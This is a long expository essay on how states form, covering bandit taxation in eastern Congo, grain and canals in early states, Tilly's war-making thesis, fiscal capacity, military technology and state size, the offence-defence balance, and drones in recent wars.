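The FDLR's accounts explain the change. An average raid took goods worth 5,465 dollars, while taxing a village brought in 17,902 dollars a year, or about 1,490 a month, so less than four months of tax matched the value of a raid. While the fighters expected to hold a village for years, ruining it would have cut off future taxes, but once they lost control of it, they no longer had this reason to spare it.

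Revenge explains little of the violence. Raids for goods made up about nine tenths of the increase. The raiders used spies to find richer households, often came at night and avoided soldiers, and they did not single out officials or militia members. Attacks rose only in villages where the raiders no longer collected regularly. If they had stolen because they had become poorer, they should have raided every village within reach. The evidence relies on people's memories and comes from a small area, with just 18 surveyed villages in Basile, but 22 FDLR fighters the team interviewed gave a similar account of the raids.

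After the operation, households' yearly taxes fell from 66.80 to 39.63 dollars, and state officials now collected them informally. Even after losses to theft, the average household kept about 24 dollars more a year. Taxes stayed lower after the raids ended, so households that escaped the violence probably ended up better off.

The FDLR was a foreign group, and foreign groups brought villagers no measurable gain in Sánchez de la Sierra's study. Yet the FDLR protected villagers while it could tax them. Expecting to stay seems to be enough to keep a bandit from plundering, even if he has no special concern for his subjects. Whether they also grow richer depends on how much he leaves them.

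### Buying the rebels out

The Congolese government had earlier regained territory by negotiation. Under the Sun City peace deal of 2004, it took rebel groups into the national army. Those groups had held 90 per cent of the villages the deal affected, but within three years they held less than 10 per cent. The share of these villages that suffered violence fell from 30 per cent to less than 10.

But the number of armed groups then began to grow, and some former rebels who had kept their own chains of command inside the army led mutinies. One new group demanded posts in the national government and the public administration for "the sons and daughters of Uvira", a town in South Kivu. Henn and colleagues see this as a commitment problem, because a government that has rewarded rebels once cannot convincingly promise to refuse the next ones. Their evidence that the deal encouraged new rebellions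 is weaker than their evidence on Kimia II, because it shows only that new groups multiplied after the deal, and the region had many other reasons for rebellion.

### Crops that a ruler can seize

Crops, like coltan and gold, differ in how easily they can be taxed. Farmers have to harvest wheat or barley within a short season and store it to eat all year, so a tax collector knows when and where to find it. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until a family wants it and rots soon after harvest. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference helped decide where states arose. In their account, rulers created a food surplus by taking part of the stored grain. The older theory held that farming itself produced more food than farmers needed, and that this surplus fed kings and soldiers. They reply that extra food would normally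 have led to a larger population and left no surplus.

Suppose a field can yield either 100 baskets of grain or cassava worth 80 baskets of grain as food, and a ruler needs a quarter of the grain to pay his guards. The farmer would keep only 75 baskets of grain, so he plants cassava, which the ruler cannot tax. In a less fertile valley, where the cassava is worth only 60 baskets, the farmer plants grain, the ruler can pay his guards, and a state arises.

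The researchers checked this against descriptions of 1,248 societies, most of them from the 19th and 20th centuries. Societies that lived on cereals had more levels of authority above the village than those that lived on roots and tubers, which had about as few as societies that did not farm. Rulers might have made their subjects grow grain, so the researchers also predicted each society's crop from its climate, and the result held. Fertile land alone made no difference. The pattern also appeared after 1492, when the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World changed how much more productive cereals were than roots in most countries.

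Mayshar and colleagues concede that no single test proves the theory, and that their tests do not show why cereals mattered. Stored grain may have encouraged rulers to tax, but it may also have led villages to build shared granaries and appoint someone to run them.

### Canals in ancient Iraq

That second possibility is closer to Hobbes's covenant than to Olson's bandit. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) found support for it in southern Iraq, where the first states formed and the land was too dry to farm without river water. Around 2850 BCE a river burst its banks and took a new course, so farmers along the old one needed long canals that several communities had to build together. States tended to form along the old course, as expected if communities wanted someone to coordinate them. If rulers had mainly wanted harvests to seize, states should have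 formed where the river still flowed.

The researchers divided the region into squares five kilometres wide and followed them from 3900 to 2700 BCE. Losing the river raised a square's chance of belonging to a state by 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 per cent over the whole period. Canals became more common in these squares, the nearest cities were more likely to build defensive walls, and the chance of finding a record of tribute there doubled. A king began to appear on clay tablets, and the heads of extended families appeared more often. These heads had long settled disputes among their own relatives. The researchers argue that the heads extended this arrangement to several families, and that the new government coordinated the canal work while the families dug.

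This may qualify Olson's remark that no large population has ever obtained peace by agreement, because the parties would have been a limited number of family heads rather than thousands of individuals. But the result is weaker evidence against Olson's stationary bandit than against a ruler who wants only the nearest harvest. A stationary bandit also has reason to pay for some canals, and whoever controls a canal can cut off farmers who do not pay, much as a roadblock stops a porter. The archaeological periods, which average about two centuries, are too long to show whether the canals or the tribute came first. Agreement and banditry can also combine, as they did in Basile, where chiefs invited in the armed men who taxed them.

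All these rulers governed on a small scale. The early Iraqi states were cities with the farmland around them, and the NDC-R taxed no more people than a large football stadium holds. At that size, family heads can bargain face to face, and a bandit can find out what each village produces. A ruler of millions has to rely on officials who may cheat him. He also has to survive against other rulers, and the FDLR lost its territory to a much larger army even though it treated its taxpayers well. Neither conquest nor agreement soon united eastern Congo's many small powers, and 132 armed groups were active there in 2017.

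## How war built states

Europe had perhaps 200 small powers around 1500 but only about 25 states by 1918. Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war." In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he argued that wars among Europe's powers had destroyed most of them and built up the governments of the rest.

### A loop that nobody planned

A ruler who wanted to beat his neighbours in war had to pay soldiers. He could fund one campaign by selling land or robbing the rich, but to fight every summer he eventually had to borrow from merchants and tax his subjects regularly. He needed officials to collect the taxes and courts to deal with people who refused to pay. Armed lords who took money from the same peasants made collection harder, so he had to buy off, defeat or disarm those lords. He could then collect more and fight larger wars, and his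 neighbours had to do the same or risk losing to him.

Tilly divided this work into four activities, each of which left organisations behind.

| Activity | Aim | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Removing rivals outside the territory | Armies, navies and supply services |
| State making | Removing rivals inside the territory | Police and surveillance |
| Protection | Removing the enemies of the ruler's supporters | Courts and assemblies where supporters could demand help |
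| Extraction | Getting the means for the other three | Tax offices and accounts |

Rulers created national states without intending to. France's national debt began in 1522, when Francis I lost Milan and borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5 per cent, to go on fighting. By the time Louis XIV died in 1715, borrowing for war had raised the debt to about 3 billion francs, or 18 years of royal revenue. Even at 5 per cent, the interest would have taken nine tenths of the king's income. Each king therefore needed tax collectors to pay for his predecessors' wars as well as his own.

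Taxes that rose in wartime seldom fell all the way back. In Britain they rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Tilly also noticed that governments grew largest where revenue was hardest to raise. Prussia had a small population but tried to match the armies of larger neighbours, and it built an immense bureaucracy to do so. England had plenty of trade to tax and needed fewer officials. Denmark could charge ships entering the Baltic, much as armed groups in Congo charged porters carrying coltan past a roadblock.

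### Protection as a racket

Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it. Someone who shields people from a danger he does not control is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. In the furniture town, a company that rents out night watchmen sells protection, while a man who collects money every week for not burning warehouses runs a racket. By this definition, a government is a racketeer to the extent that it taxes people for protection against threats that are imaginary or that it caused itself. A clear example is a king who invades his neighbour and then taxes his subjects to fight off the counterattack.

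In early modern Europe, rulers and criminals were often hard to tell apart, although Tilly did not mean that all rulers were criminals. Kings licensed pirates and recruited outlaws, and many soldiers became bandits when a war ended.

The economic historian Frederic Lane had already treated protection as a business whose customers have to buy. In his example, as Tilly gives it, a prince spends 50 million pounds on holding off enemies and controlling his subjects, and collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the difference of 25 million tribute. One of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds of these taxes and gets safe access to world markets, while his foreign competitors pay 15 pounds to their own princes. Lane called the merchant's 5-pound advantage a protection rent. The merchant can cut his prices by nearly that much and still earn more than his competitors.

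The merchant may therefore support a war. If the prince's warships harass the foreigners until their protection costs 20 pounds, the merchant's rent doubles to 10 pounds even though his own taxes have not fallen.

Lane expected a government's behaviour to depend on who owned it. Citizens in control would want taxes close to the 50 million that protection costs. A monarch would want to maximise the gap between taxes and costs. Officers who owned the government would raise their own pay, so the cost of protection might rise to 65 million while taxes stayed as high as people would bear.

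Lane also thought that control of violence tends towards monopoly. Competition usually lowers prices, but two protectors competing in one street make protection more expensive, because each needs enough guards to resist the other and the street pays for both. He added that large protectors have lower average costs, since a force strong enough to keep raiders out of one valley can often cover the next for little more. If he was right, Nozick's prediction that one agency would win is more likely to hold than Friedman's hope for thousands of competing firms. Tilly accepted much of this but objected to calling taxpayers customers, because a customer can normally refuse to buy without being punished.

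*Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) models European rulers as a cartel whose members recognised one another's borders to avoid competing for the same subjects, which kept tax revenues high. In this model, rulers can gain from stable borders as well as from conquest.

### Rulers with soldiers and rulers with bankers

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that the pressure of war produced different governments because rulers had different resources at home. Russia and Prussia had few rich towns, so their rulers took men and food by force, relying on landlords who controlled the peasants. Venice and the Dutch Republic had merchants who could lend money and hire ships and soldiers, and who kept the government small and largely under their control. France and England had both great landlords and rich cities, and Tilly called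 their path "capitalized coercion". He thought this kind of state eventually prevailed because it could pay for large armies and fill them with its own people.

Tilly's 1985 essay offered illustrations but, as he admitted, "no evidence worthy of the name". Later researchers have separately tested two of its claims, that war made states larger and that it made them better at raising money.

### Did war make states larger?

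Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped European states from 1100 to 1790, counting as a state any territory that could tax, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation. The average state grew from 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres between 1400 and 1790. A few very large states account for this growth, while the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, small enough to cross on foot in a day. Large states were more likely to disappear than small ones.

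Abramson attributes the small states to the growth of towns. They clustered in a belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, where cities were rich enough to hire their own defenders. In the 15th century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Since independence might have helped towns to grow, he used changes in climate to predict where towns would grow, and still found that town growth led to small states.

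Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, replied that Abramson had not matched changes in territory to particular wars. They combined his maps with a list of 346 wars between states. They also measured state size differently, by the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe lay in the same state. That chance rose from 9 per cent in 1490 to 23 per cent in 1790.

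The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose one state holds half a continent and 50 others hold 1 per cent each. Two places chosen at random then have a 25.5 per cent chance of sharing a government. If every small state splits in two, the typical state halves in size, but the chance falls only to 25.25 per cent.

Cederman and colleagues found that small states were more likely than large ones to disappear during wars, but less likely to disappear in peacetime. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by fighting. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war, although land gained by threatening a weak neighbour would count as peaceful here. War therefore helped to make the great powers, but it did not eliminate Europe's small states before the French Revolution, so Tilly's statement fits France or Prussia better than the Rhineland.

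### Did war make states stronger?

In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) compared taxes in 103 countries with the share of years each spent in foreign wars between 1816 (or independence, if later) and 1975. A country with an extra tenth of those years at war scored about 0.06 higher on a 0-to-1 measure of taxes relative to national income. Unlike Tilly, they argue that defence against foreigners benefits everyone, so groups that quarrel over how to share tax money may still agree to build a tax system for defence. Britain introduced its first income tax to fight Napoleon's France, and the United States introduced its first during its Civil War.

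Besley and Persson claimed only a correlation between war and strong states. It weakens when they compare countries within the same region, so it may largely reflect the difference between Western Europe and places such as Africa. States that war destroyed are missing from the data. Strong states may also choose to fight more often.

A harder problem for Tilly is that medieval Europe had many wars but few strong governments. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that war rewards a ruler for building a tax system only if money helps him win. The contest formula used earlier for clans illustrates their reasoning. Suppose two rulers each collect 100 a year and will fight a war, with the winner taking the revenue of both. One could raise his revenue to 150 by taking tax collection away from his nobles. In peacetime this reform is worth 50 to him.

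| How much money matters in war | Expected revenue without reform | With reform | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (m = 0) | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| Somewhat (m = 1) | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| A great deal (m = 2) | 100 | 173 | 73 |

If money makes no difference to who wins a war, a ruler who builds a tax system has an even chance of losing it to his enemy, so the threat of war discourages reform. If money matters a great deal, the threat encourages reform. A ruler who must spend 40 to overcome his nobles reforms in peacetime, or under the threat of war if m, the importance of money in war, is 2, but not if m is 0. A ruler with stronger nobles, who must spend 80, does not reform in any of these cases. When m is 2, he has only a 31 per cent chance of beating a rival who has reformed.

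Gennaioli and Voth found, using data on 374 battles, that money became more important to victory after 1500, as gunpowder and standing armies made war more expensive. As their theory predicts, states then diverged in how much tax they raised. The yearly tax per person in England rose from about 1.5 days of an urban wage in 1500 to 15.5 in the 1780s, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's nobles could block reform because their assembly required unanimity. Its revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves.

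### What rulers inherited

If strong nobles could decide a state's fate, its history before 1500 matters. In *Sacred Foundations* (2023), the political scientist Anna Grzymała-Busse traces much of that history to the medieval church. Popes had trained clerks, written records, courts and taxes before most kings did, and kings copied these methods and employed churchmen to run them. Popes also feared a strong emperor and worked to keep Germany and Italy divided. Other scholars stress marriage and inheritance. Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma, for example, argue that Europe's realms grew when families began leaving everything to the eldest son instead of dividing it.

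These accounts explain why rulers began the age of expensive war with such different governments. They don't explain as well why taxes then rose so fast, so they are more useful for completing Tilly's argument than for replacing it.

Medieval rulers also left their successors parliaments. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025), in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution*, point out that these assemblies controlled the taxes for war while the king controlled the spending. Members hesitated to approve taxes that he might spend on something else. As war became more expensive, this deadlock became more dangerous, and one side had to take over the other's power.

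Cox and colleagues followed 101 territories in nine monarchies from 1500 to 1800. If a monarch had been at war throughout the previous ten years, the chance that he would cut a territory's parliamentary power over taxes in a given year was 3.6 percentage points higher than if he had not fought at all. By 1789 the monarch controlled both taxes and spending in more than half the territories, and parliament had won control of spending in only 10 per cent. The Ottoman sultan already controlled both, so his wars expanded the empire without forcing a similar change.

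The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) shows in more detail how kings and princes won. *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy* (Bosshart and Weigand, 2025) covers 2,230 towns in 478 German and neighbouring states. Where troops had passed through, a town's regional parliament was 67 per cent more likely to disappear, and direct taxation by the ruler increased sharply. Armies might have marched mostly through places that were already changing, so Bosshart and Weigand used secret military letters to find routes that commanders had considered but not taken. The result held when they accounted for these routes.

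The effect came mainly from towns whose ruler was allied with the army. Like a stationary bandit, an allied army had reason not to plunder, so the ruler's officials collected its supplies in an orderly way. After the war he kept the officials and no longer needed the parliament. But towns with a history of suing their ruler in the empire's high court were no more likely to lose their parliaments when troops came. The stronger governments did not necessarily serve people better. In the late 19th century, towns that had seen troops had lower life expectancy and fewer state hospitals.

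### Winners and losers in Latin America

The sociologist Miguel Centeno, a follower of Tilly, argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that war did much less to build states in Latin America. Wars there were limited, and governments paid for them with customs duties and foreign loans, so they had less reason to build the bureaucracy needed to tax income.

Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back In* (2024), replies that Centeno's argument suits the 20th century better than the 19th, when Latin America had almost twice as many wars between states as Europe. He thinks earlier writers missed war's effect on states because they did not separate winners from losers. Both sides raise armies and taxes while they fight. The people who did this become popular if their side wins, and their offices survive, but defeat discredits them and their opponents undo much of their work.

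Schenoni's main example is Paraguay. In 1864 it had a more capable state than Argentina, whose provinces had recently been fighting one another. It then went to war with Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, mobilised more heavily than they did, and lost. By the end of the century Argentina had a dense railway network and twice Paraguay's literacy rate. The war also killed a very large share of Paraguay's population, so its officials' loss of prestige cannot explain the whole gap. But Schenoni notes that most of the gap opened in the decades after the fighting.

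His statistical test compares winners with losers before and after their wars. The two groups had been developing similarly, but the losers then fell behind in railways and in government revenue per person, and the effect lasted more than twenty years, according to his summary, *How War Made the State*. He also found that military disputes did not bring in more foreign loans or customs revenue. Governments apparently paid for the disputes by letting their currencies lose value, which taxes everyone who holds money. Coups and civil wars were twice as likely during international wars.

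The test works only if luck decided many of these wars. Otherwise, the winners might just be states that were about to succeed anyway. If Schenoni is right, a study that measures only whether a country fought will average the winners' gains with the losers' losses, and may find almost no effect.

### Africa and armies paid from abroad

In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued that rulers in most of precolonial Africa had little reason to fight over land, because land was plentiful and people were scarce. Suppose a garrison to hold a district costs 100 a year, and each household pays a tax of 1. A district with 500 households brings in a surplus of 400, while one with 50 households loses 50. Empty land nearby also made it easier for people to leave a ruler they disliked. Rulers therefore raided for captives and tribute, and put less effort into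 governing distant territory.

Independence changed this less than European history might suggest. African governments agreed in 1964 to respect colonial borders, so even a very weak state was unlikely to lose its territory to a neighbour. This spared Africa many wars of conquest but removed one reason for governments to build a tax system that reached the countryside.

Even if Herbst is right, war in Africa did produce states. In *Is Africa Different?*, Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato (2015) found that these states could raise money but also suffered a great deal of internal conflict, and called them "special-interest states". Besley and Persson's theory suggests why such states might use their revenue differently. A foreign invasion gives rival groups a common interest in paying taxes, but a group that expects a civil war has reason to fear that its enemies will take over the tax office. Most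 African wars since independence have been civil wars.

Tilly had another explanation for why many newer states had strong armies and little else. European kings had to get men and money from their own subjects, who resisted and won courts, assemblies and other concessions in return. During the Cold War, a general in a newer state could get weapons from Washington or Moscow instead. Outsiders also guaranteed his borders, so he could use the army to seize power at home. The poor record of foreign-backed groups in eastern Congo is consistent with this.

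Suppose an army costs 100 a year and its commander can raise 30 from a mine. In the Europe Tilly described, he would have had to get the other 70 from farmers and merchants, and protect them well enough that they could keep producing it. If a foreign ally sends him the 70, he does not need the farmers and merchants. He may even do better by driving farmers off land near the mine. A war funded this way can destroy schools, roads and tax offices without giving anyone a reason to rebuild them.

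War has also stopped enlarging states in Europe. According to Cederman and colleagues, the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe share a government rose above 30 per cent in the 19th century and has since fallen to 17 per cent, about the same as in the early 17th century. Nationalism broke up the Habsburg, Ottoman and Soviet empires, and governments came to treat conquest as illegitimate. Many of the small countries that resulted are rich, collect high taxes and have never won a major war.

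## Military technology and the size of states

A small country's chances of staying independent depend partly on the weapons of its time. An army weakens as it moves away from home, which limits how much territory one ruler can hold. Forts, cannon and warships cost a great deal before they are of any use, so a state also needs enough territory to pay for them. New weapons and better transport can change both limits.

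### Strength and distance

Soldiers far from home need food, transport and guards for their supply lines, so fewer of them can fight. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate at which an army weakens with distance the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains his diagram, in which two countries lie at different points on a line and are equally strong at some point between them.

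Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at its capital, country B has 60, and the capitals are 200 kilometres apart. If each army loses one unit of strength per kilometre from its capital, A can reach 100 kilometres and B can reach 60, so neither can hold the 40 kilometres in between. If better roads cut the loss to half a unit, the two are equally strong 140 kilometres from A's capital.

| Strength lost per kilometre | Where the two are equally strong | Strength of each there |
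|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere, because neither reaches the middle | None |
| 0.5 | 140 km from A's capital | 30 |
| 0.25 | 180 km from A's capital | 55 |
| 0.2 | 200 km, at B's capital | 60 |

Power A starts with 40 more units of strength than power B, so B can hold out as long as A loses more than 40 units on the way. Cheaper transport reduces this loss, which helps strong powers more than weak ones and favours larger states.

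A base abroad shortens the distance an army must travel. If armies lose half a unit of strength per kilometre, A could station its army 60 kilometres closer to B and push the point of equal strength from 140 kilometres to 170. Without the base, it would need 30 more units of strength to gain the same 30 kilometres. Boulding concluded, with many reservations, that the United States would gain more in the Cold War by keeping forces in Europe than by increasing its total power. He later thought that aircraft and missiles had made distance much less important.

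The gradient also suggests where people will fight. If A is stronger than B even at B's capital, B should give in, so battles are more likely where the two sides are about equally strong. Buhaug (2010) applied this reasoning to civil wars in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, testing whether rebels fight farther from the capital when the government is stronger. Eastern Congo, which has many armed groups, is about 1,500 kilometres from the country's capital. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars generally overlook the gradient in debating whether equal or unequal powers are more likely to clash.

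### Castles, cannon and new walls

Before cannon, a walled town or castle was very hard to take, so a lord with a good castle could often defy his king. Builders made walls tall and fairly thin to keep out soldiers and the stones that siege engines threw. According to *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022), most cities that fell in this period fell to internal revolts rather than to foreign armies.

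Cannon changed this over about 75 years. Charles VII of France used cannon in the 1430s and 1440s to retake towns from the English, and in 1453 the Ottomans broke through the walls of Constantinople with a huge gun designed by a Hungarian named Orban. Bean (1973) argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* that such changes in warfare raised the size a state needed to survive.

His thesis depends on fixed costs, which stay the same however much the buyer uses the equipment. Suppose starving out a castle costs 60, while a set of siege cannon costs 100 to buy and reduces the cost of each siege to 10. A king who has to subdue 20 castles would spend 300 with cannon instead of 1,200 without them, but a baron who wants only his neighbour's castle would spend 110 instead of 60.

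Firearms also made numbers more valuable in battle. In hand-to-hand fighting, only the front ranks can strike. If 300 soldiers fight 200 equally good ones one-on-one, 100 of the larger force survive. When every soldier can shoot at any enemy, the larger force kills faster and spreads the enemy's fire over more men, so about 224 survive. *The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"* concludes that with such weapons an army's capability increases with the square of its size, and that ancient and medieval armies had no such advantage. In the contest formula, this is like raising decisiveness from 1 to 2.

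Around 1525, Italian engineers countered cannon with the *trace italienne*, a design with low, thick walls and angled bastions from which defenders could fire their own guns along every approach. Besiegers often had to go back to starving towns out. If large states had owed their advantage to cannon alone, this design should have saved the small ones.

New fortifications saved only the cities that could afford them. Siena built new walls in 1553, when Florence threatened it, but had too little money left to hire enough soldiers to defend them and soon surrendered. Antwerp finished its walls, but the expense strained its finances for decades.

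Large states could pay for defence more easily, partly because a bigger territory has less border for each square kilometre of land. Suppose a ruler collects 50 a year from each square kilometre and pays 500 a year to fortify each kilometre of border. A square territory 20 kilometres across brings in 20,000 and costs 40,000 to defend. One 40 kilometres across breaks even at 80,000, and one 80 kilometres across brings in 320,000 and costs 160,000. If new walls double the cost of defence, the largest state only breaks even and the smaller two cannot cover the cost. Better defences can therefore favour large states too, if they are expensive enough.

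Several towns could have shared the cost of walls without merging, but a town in the interior benefits from walls at the border whether or not it contributes. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, won territory from Denmark in the 14th century but later gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to guard it. In the Dutch Republic, Delft stopped its rival, The Hague, from building walls.

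Mangini and Petroff tested this theory with data on more than 6,000 European towns. The older defences were spread fairly evenly, but walls that could resist cannon were more common near borders and in places where states were consolidating their territory. Before cannon, towns near limestone were more likely to build new walls. Afterwards, being near limestone made no difference, apparently because states chose sites for strategic reasons and paid to bring the stone. This is stronger evidence that states paid for the new walls than that the walls created states, since a ruler who had already conquered a region would also fortify its edge. The theory does help explain why the rich city-states in Abramson's study survived for so long, because they could pay for modern walls themselves.

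*The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* supports the general point about fixed costs with an experiment in which participants were more likely to end up with exclusive territories when entering a conflict had a higher fixed cost.

Historians disagree about when the decisive change came. Michael Roberts placed a "military revolution" between 1560 and 1660, when drilled lines of musketeers led to much larger armies. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution, 1560–1660* (1976), replied that Roberts had overstated the importance of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* places the changes earlier, in a war that ended in 1453. The dates affect how well Bean's thesis holds up. According to *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, artillery made most fortifications obsolete only briefly in the later 15th century,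 after which sieges again dominated war. If so, cannon gave attackers an advantage for too short a time to explain three centuries of growth in large states. The rising cost of walls and armies is a better explanation. Spain supported an estimated 200,000 men in the 1590s, and France perhaps 400,000 a century later, although all such figures are doubtful.

Transport had a similar effect in the 19th century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* compares thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and attributes mass armies mainly to the railway rather than to the French Revolution. Precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful.

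### Taxes, tastes and danger

A ruler who can take a territory may still not find it worth having. In *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (1977), David Friedman assumed that governments try to maximize tax revenue after collection costs. A disputed territory should then go to the ruler who gains most from it, because he will spend most to win it. Friedman's main predictions, as quoted by Isegoria, are that taxing trade favours large nations, taxing land favours small ones, and taxing labour favours closed borders or a shared culture.

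Like several bandits in one valley, five lords who each charge a toll on the same river collect less in total than a single ruler of the whole river would, so he can outspend all five to get it. Land cannot move away, so a small lord can tax it about as well as a large one. Thousand Nations' *Secession Week 2010* (2010) explains that workers can leave, but are less likely to if the nearest border is far away or people across it speak another language. The theory fits kings who kept what they collected better than it fits elected governments, and it assumes that a ruler who would gain from a territory can find the money to fight for it.

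In the model of Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, it is voters who choose the borders. They weigh the savings of a large country against the disadvantage of sharing a government with people who want different things. The model places everyone along a line, where neighbours have similar tastes. Each country has one government, whose cost, K, is the same whatever the country's size. People dislike being far from their government, in place or in taste, and g measures how much. When citizens of different countries meet, there is a chance p that they come into conflict over a stake e, and the country that spends more on arms gets more of it. The number of countries that survives a vote is the whole number closest to

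√((g − pe) / 2K)

If g is 200, K is 1 and there is no danger of conflict, the formula gives ten countries. An eleventh would raise everyone's taxes by 1, but the median voter would value a closer government at only about 0.9. If danger raises pe to 150, the number falls to five. Danger favours larger countries because their defence costs less per head and their citizens have fewer dealings with foreigners. As danger declines, people can live in smaller countries, but the break-up of large ones may bring new conflicts. For example, in a world of two equal countries, half of all random meetings are between foreigners. If half of those lead to conflict, a quarter of all meetings do. If the danger falls to 45 per cent but the world splits into three equal countries, two-thirds of meetings are between foreigners, and 30 per cent of all meetings lead to conflict.

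This fits the years after the Cold War. A reader of A Thousand Nations counted 20 new states formed by secession in the 1990s, compared with one in the previous two decades. But most of them came from the collapse of communist states, which had many other reasons to break up. Alesina and Spolaore acknowledge that their model leaves out alliances, which let small countries share the cost of defence without merging. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, Finland and Sweden joined NATO and kept their own governments.

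Friedman reviewed a later book by Alesina and Spolaore for the Independent Institute. He noted that their own data do not show significantly lower defence spending per head in larger countries, although larger countries do spend less per head on schools, where he saw little reason to expect savings from size. He considered this a poor test, because a country that can defend itself cheaply may choose to buy more defence. He also showed that their result that democracy makes countries too small reverses if the people farthest from the centre suffer especially heavy losses. Alesina and Spolaore's claim about danger is more convincing than their claim about the ideal size of countries, because it requires only that large countries be safer, while the ideal size depends on exactly how people's tastes differ.

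### Can anyone measure the balance?

The danger a state faces also depends on the offence-defence balance. Robert Jervis combined this balance with whether weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence, which gave him four cases.

| | Weapons for attack and defence look alike | They look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case: states arm heavily and have reason to strike first | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but must act quickly once an aggressor arms |
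| **Defence has the advantage** | States alarm one another, but each can be safe with modest forces | The safest case |

Critics object that the balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker has to spend three million dollars to beat a defender who spent one million, the balance is three to one in favour of defence. The definition is clear, but people usually learn the ratio only by fighting. Before 1914, European leaders failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence.

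A further objection is that most weapons serve both attack and defence. A fortress, for example, frees soldiers to attack elsewhere. Results also depend on how armies use their weapons. France had about as many tanks as Germany in 1940, but spread many of them among its infantry while Germany massed its own. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes that some theorists doubt whether states can signal peaceful aims through the forces they build, since an aggressor has reason to mislead others. These objections make it hard to give a whole period a single score, but they matter less for narrower questions, such as how hard it is to take a walled town.

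A greater advantage for offence does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. When offence has a strong advantage, war is likely but short. States do worst in between, where they pay for large forces and fight large wars when deterrence fails.

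Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance can also change with the size of the forces. Suppose two sides have equal numbers, and the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender does not know which, so he spreads his troops evenly. No more than 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender he meets there.

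| Soldiers on each side | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the attacker can overwhelm a thinly held point, but as both grow, the defender eventually has enough troops everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to help the attacker first and then the defender, wherever the defender can cover every point and has the advantage at each one. Small states therefore have another reason to merge or form alliances, since a long border with few troops is the easiest to break through.

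### Drones, cyber attack and AI

Missiles may not follow this pattern. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops 80 per cent of them, two out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100 do. The damage keeps growing with the size of the attack unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, but they would probably get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

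Attacks by drone swarms were described as speculative in 2019. In September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night. Ukraine has developed cheap interceptor drones because shooting down every drone with a missile would cost far more than the drones themselves.

Small drones have mostly helped the defender on the battlefield, because troops and vehicles that gather for an attack are easy to see and hit from the air. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this amounts to lowering the number of soldiers who can usefully fight at one point. If each side has 20,000 soldiers and that number falls from 10,000 to 5,000, the number of attackers who break through falls from 12,000 to 4,000.

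Drones also let weak forces strike far from home. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and hit bombers at air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. From late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones, and most large shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. These cases are good evidence that a small force can now make a place very dangerous for a stronger one to use, though the Houthis could not tax the Red Sea as a ruler taxes a province. They are weaker evidence that small forces can do this without outside help, because Ukraine uses millions of drones a year with foreign money and parts, and the Houthis had Iranian support.

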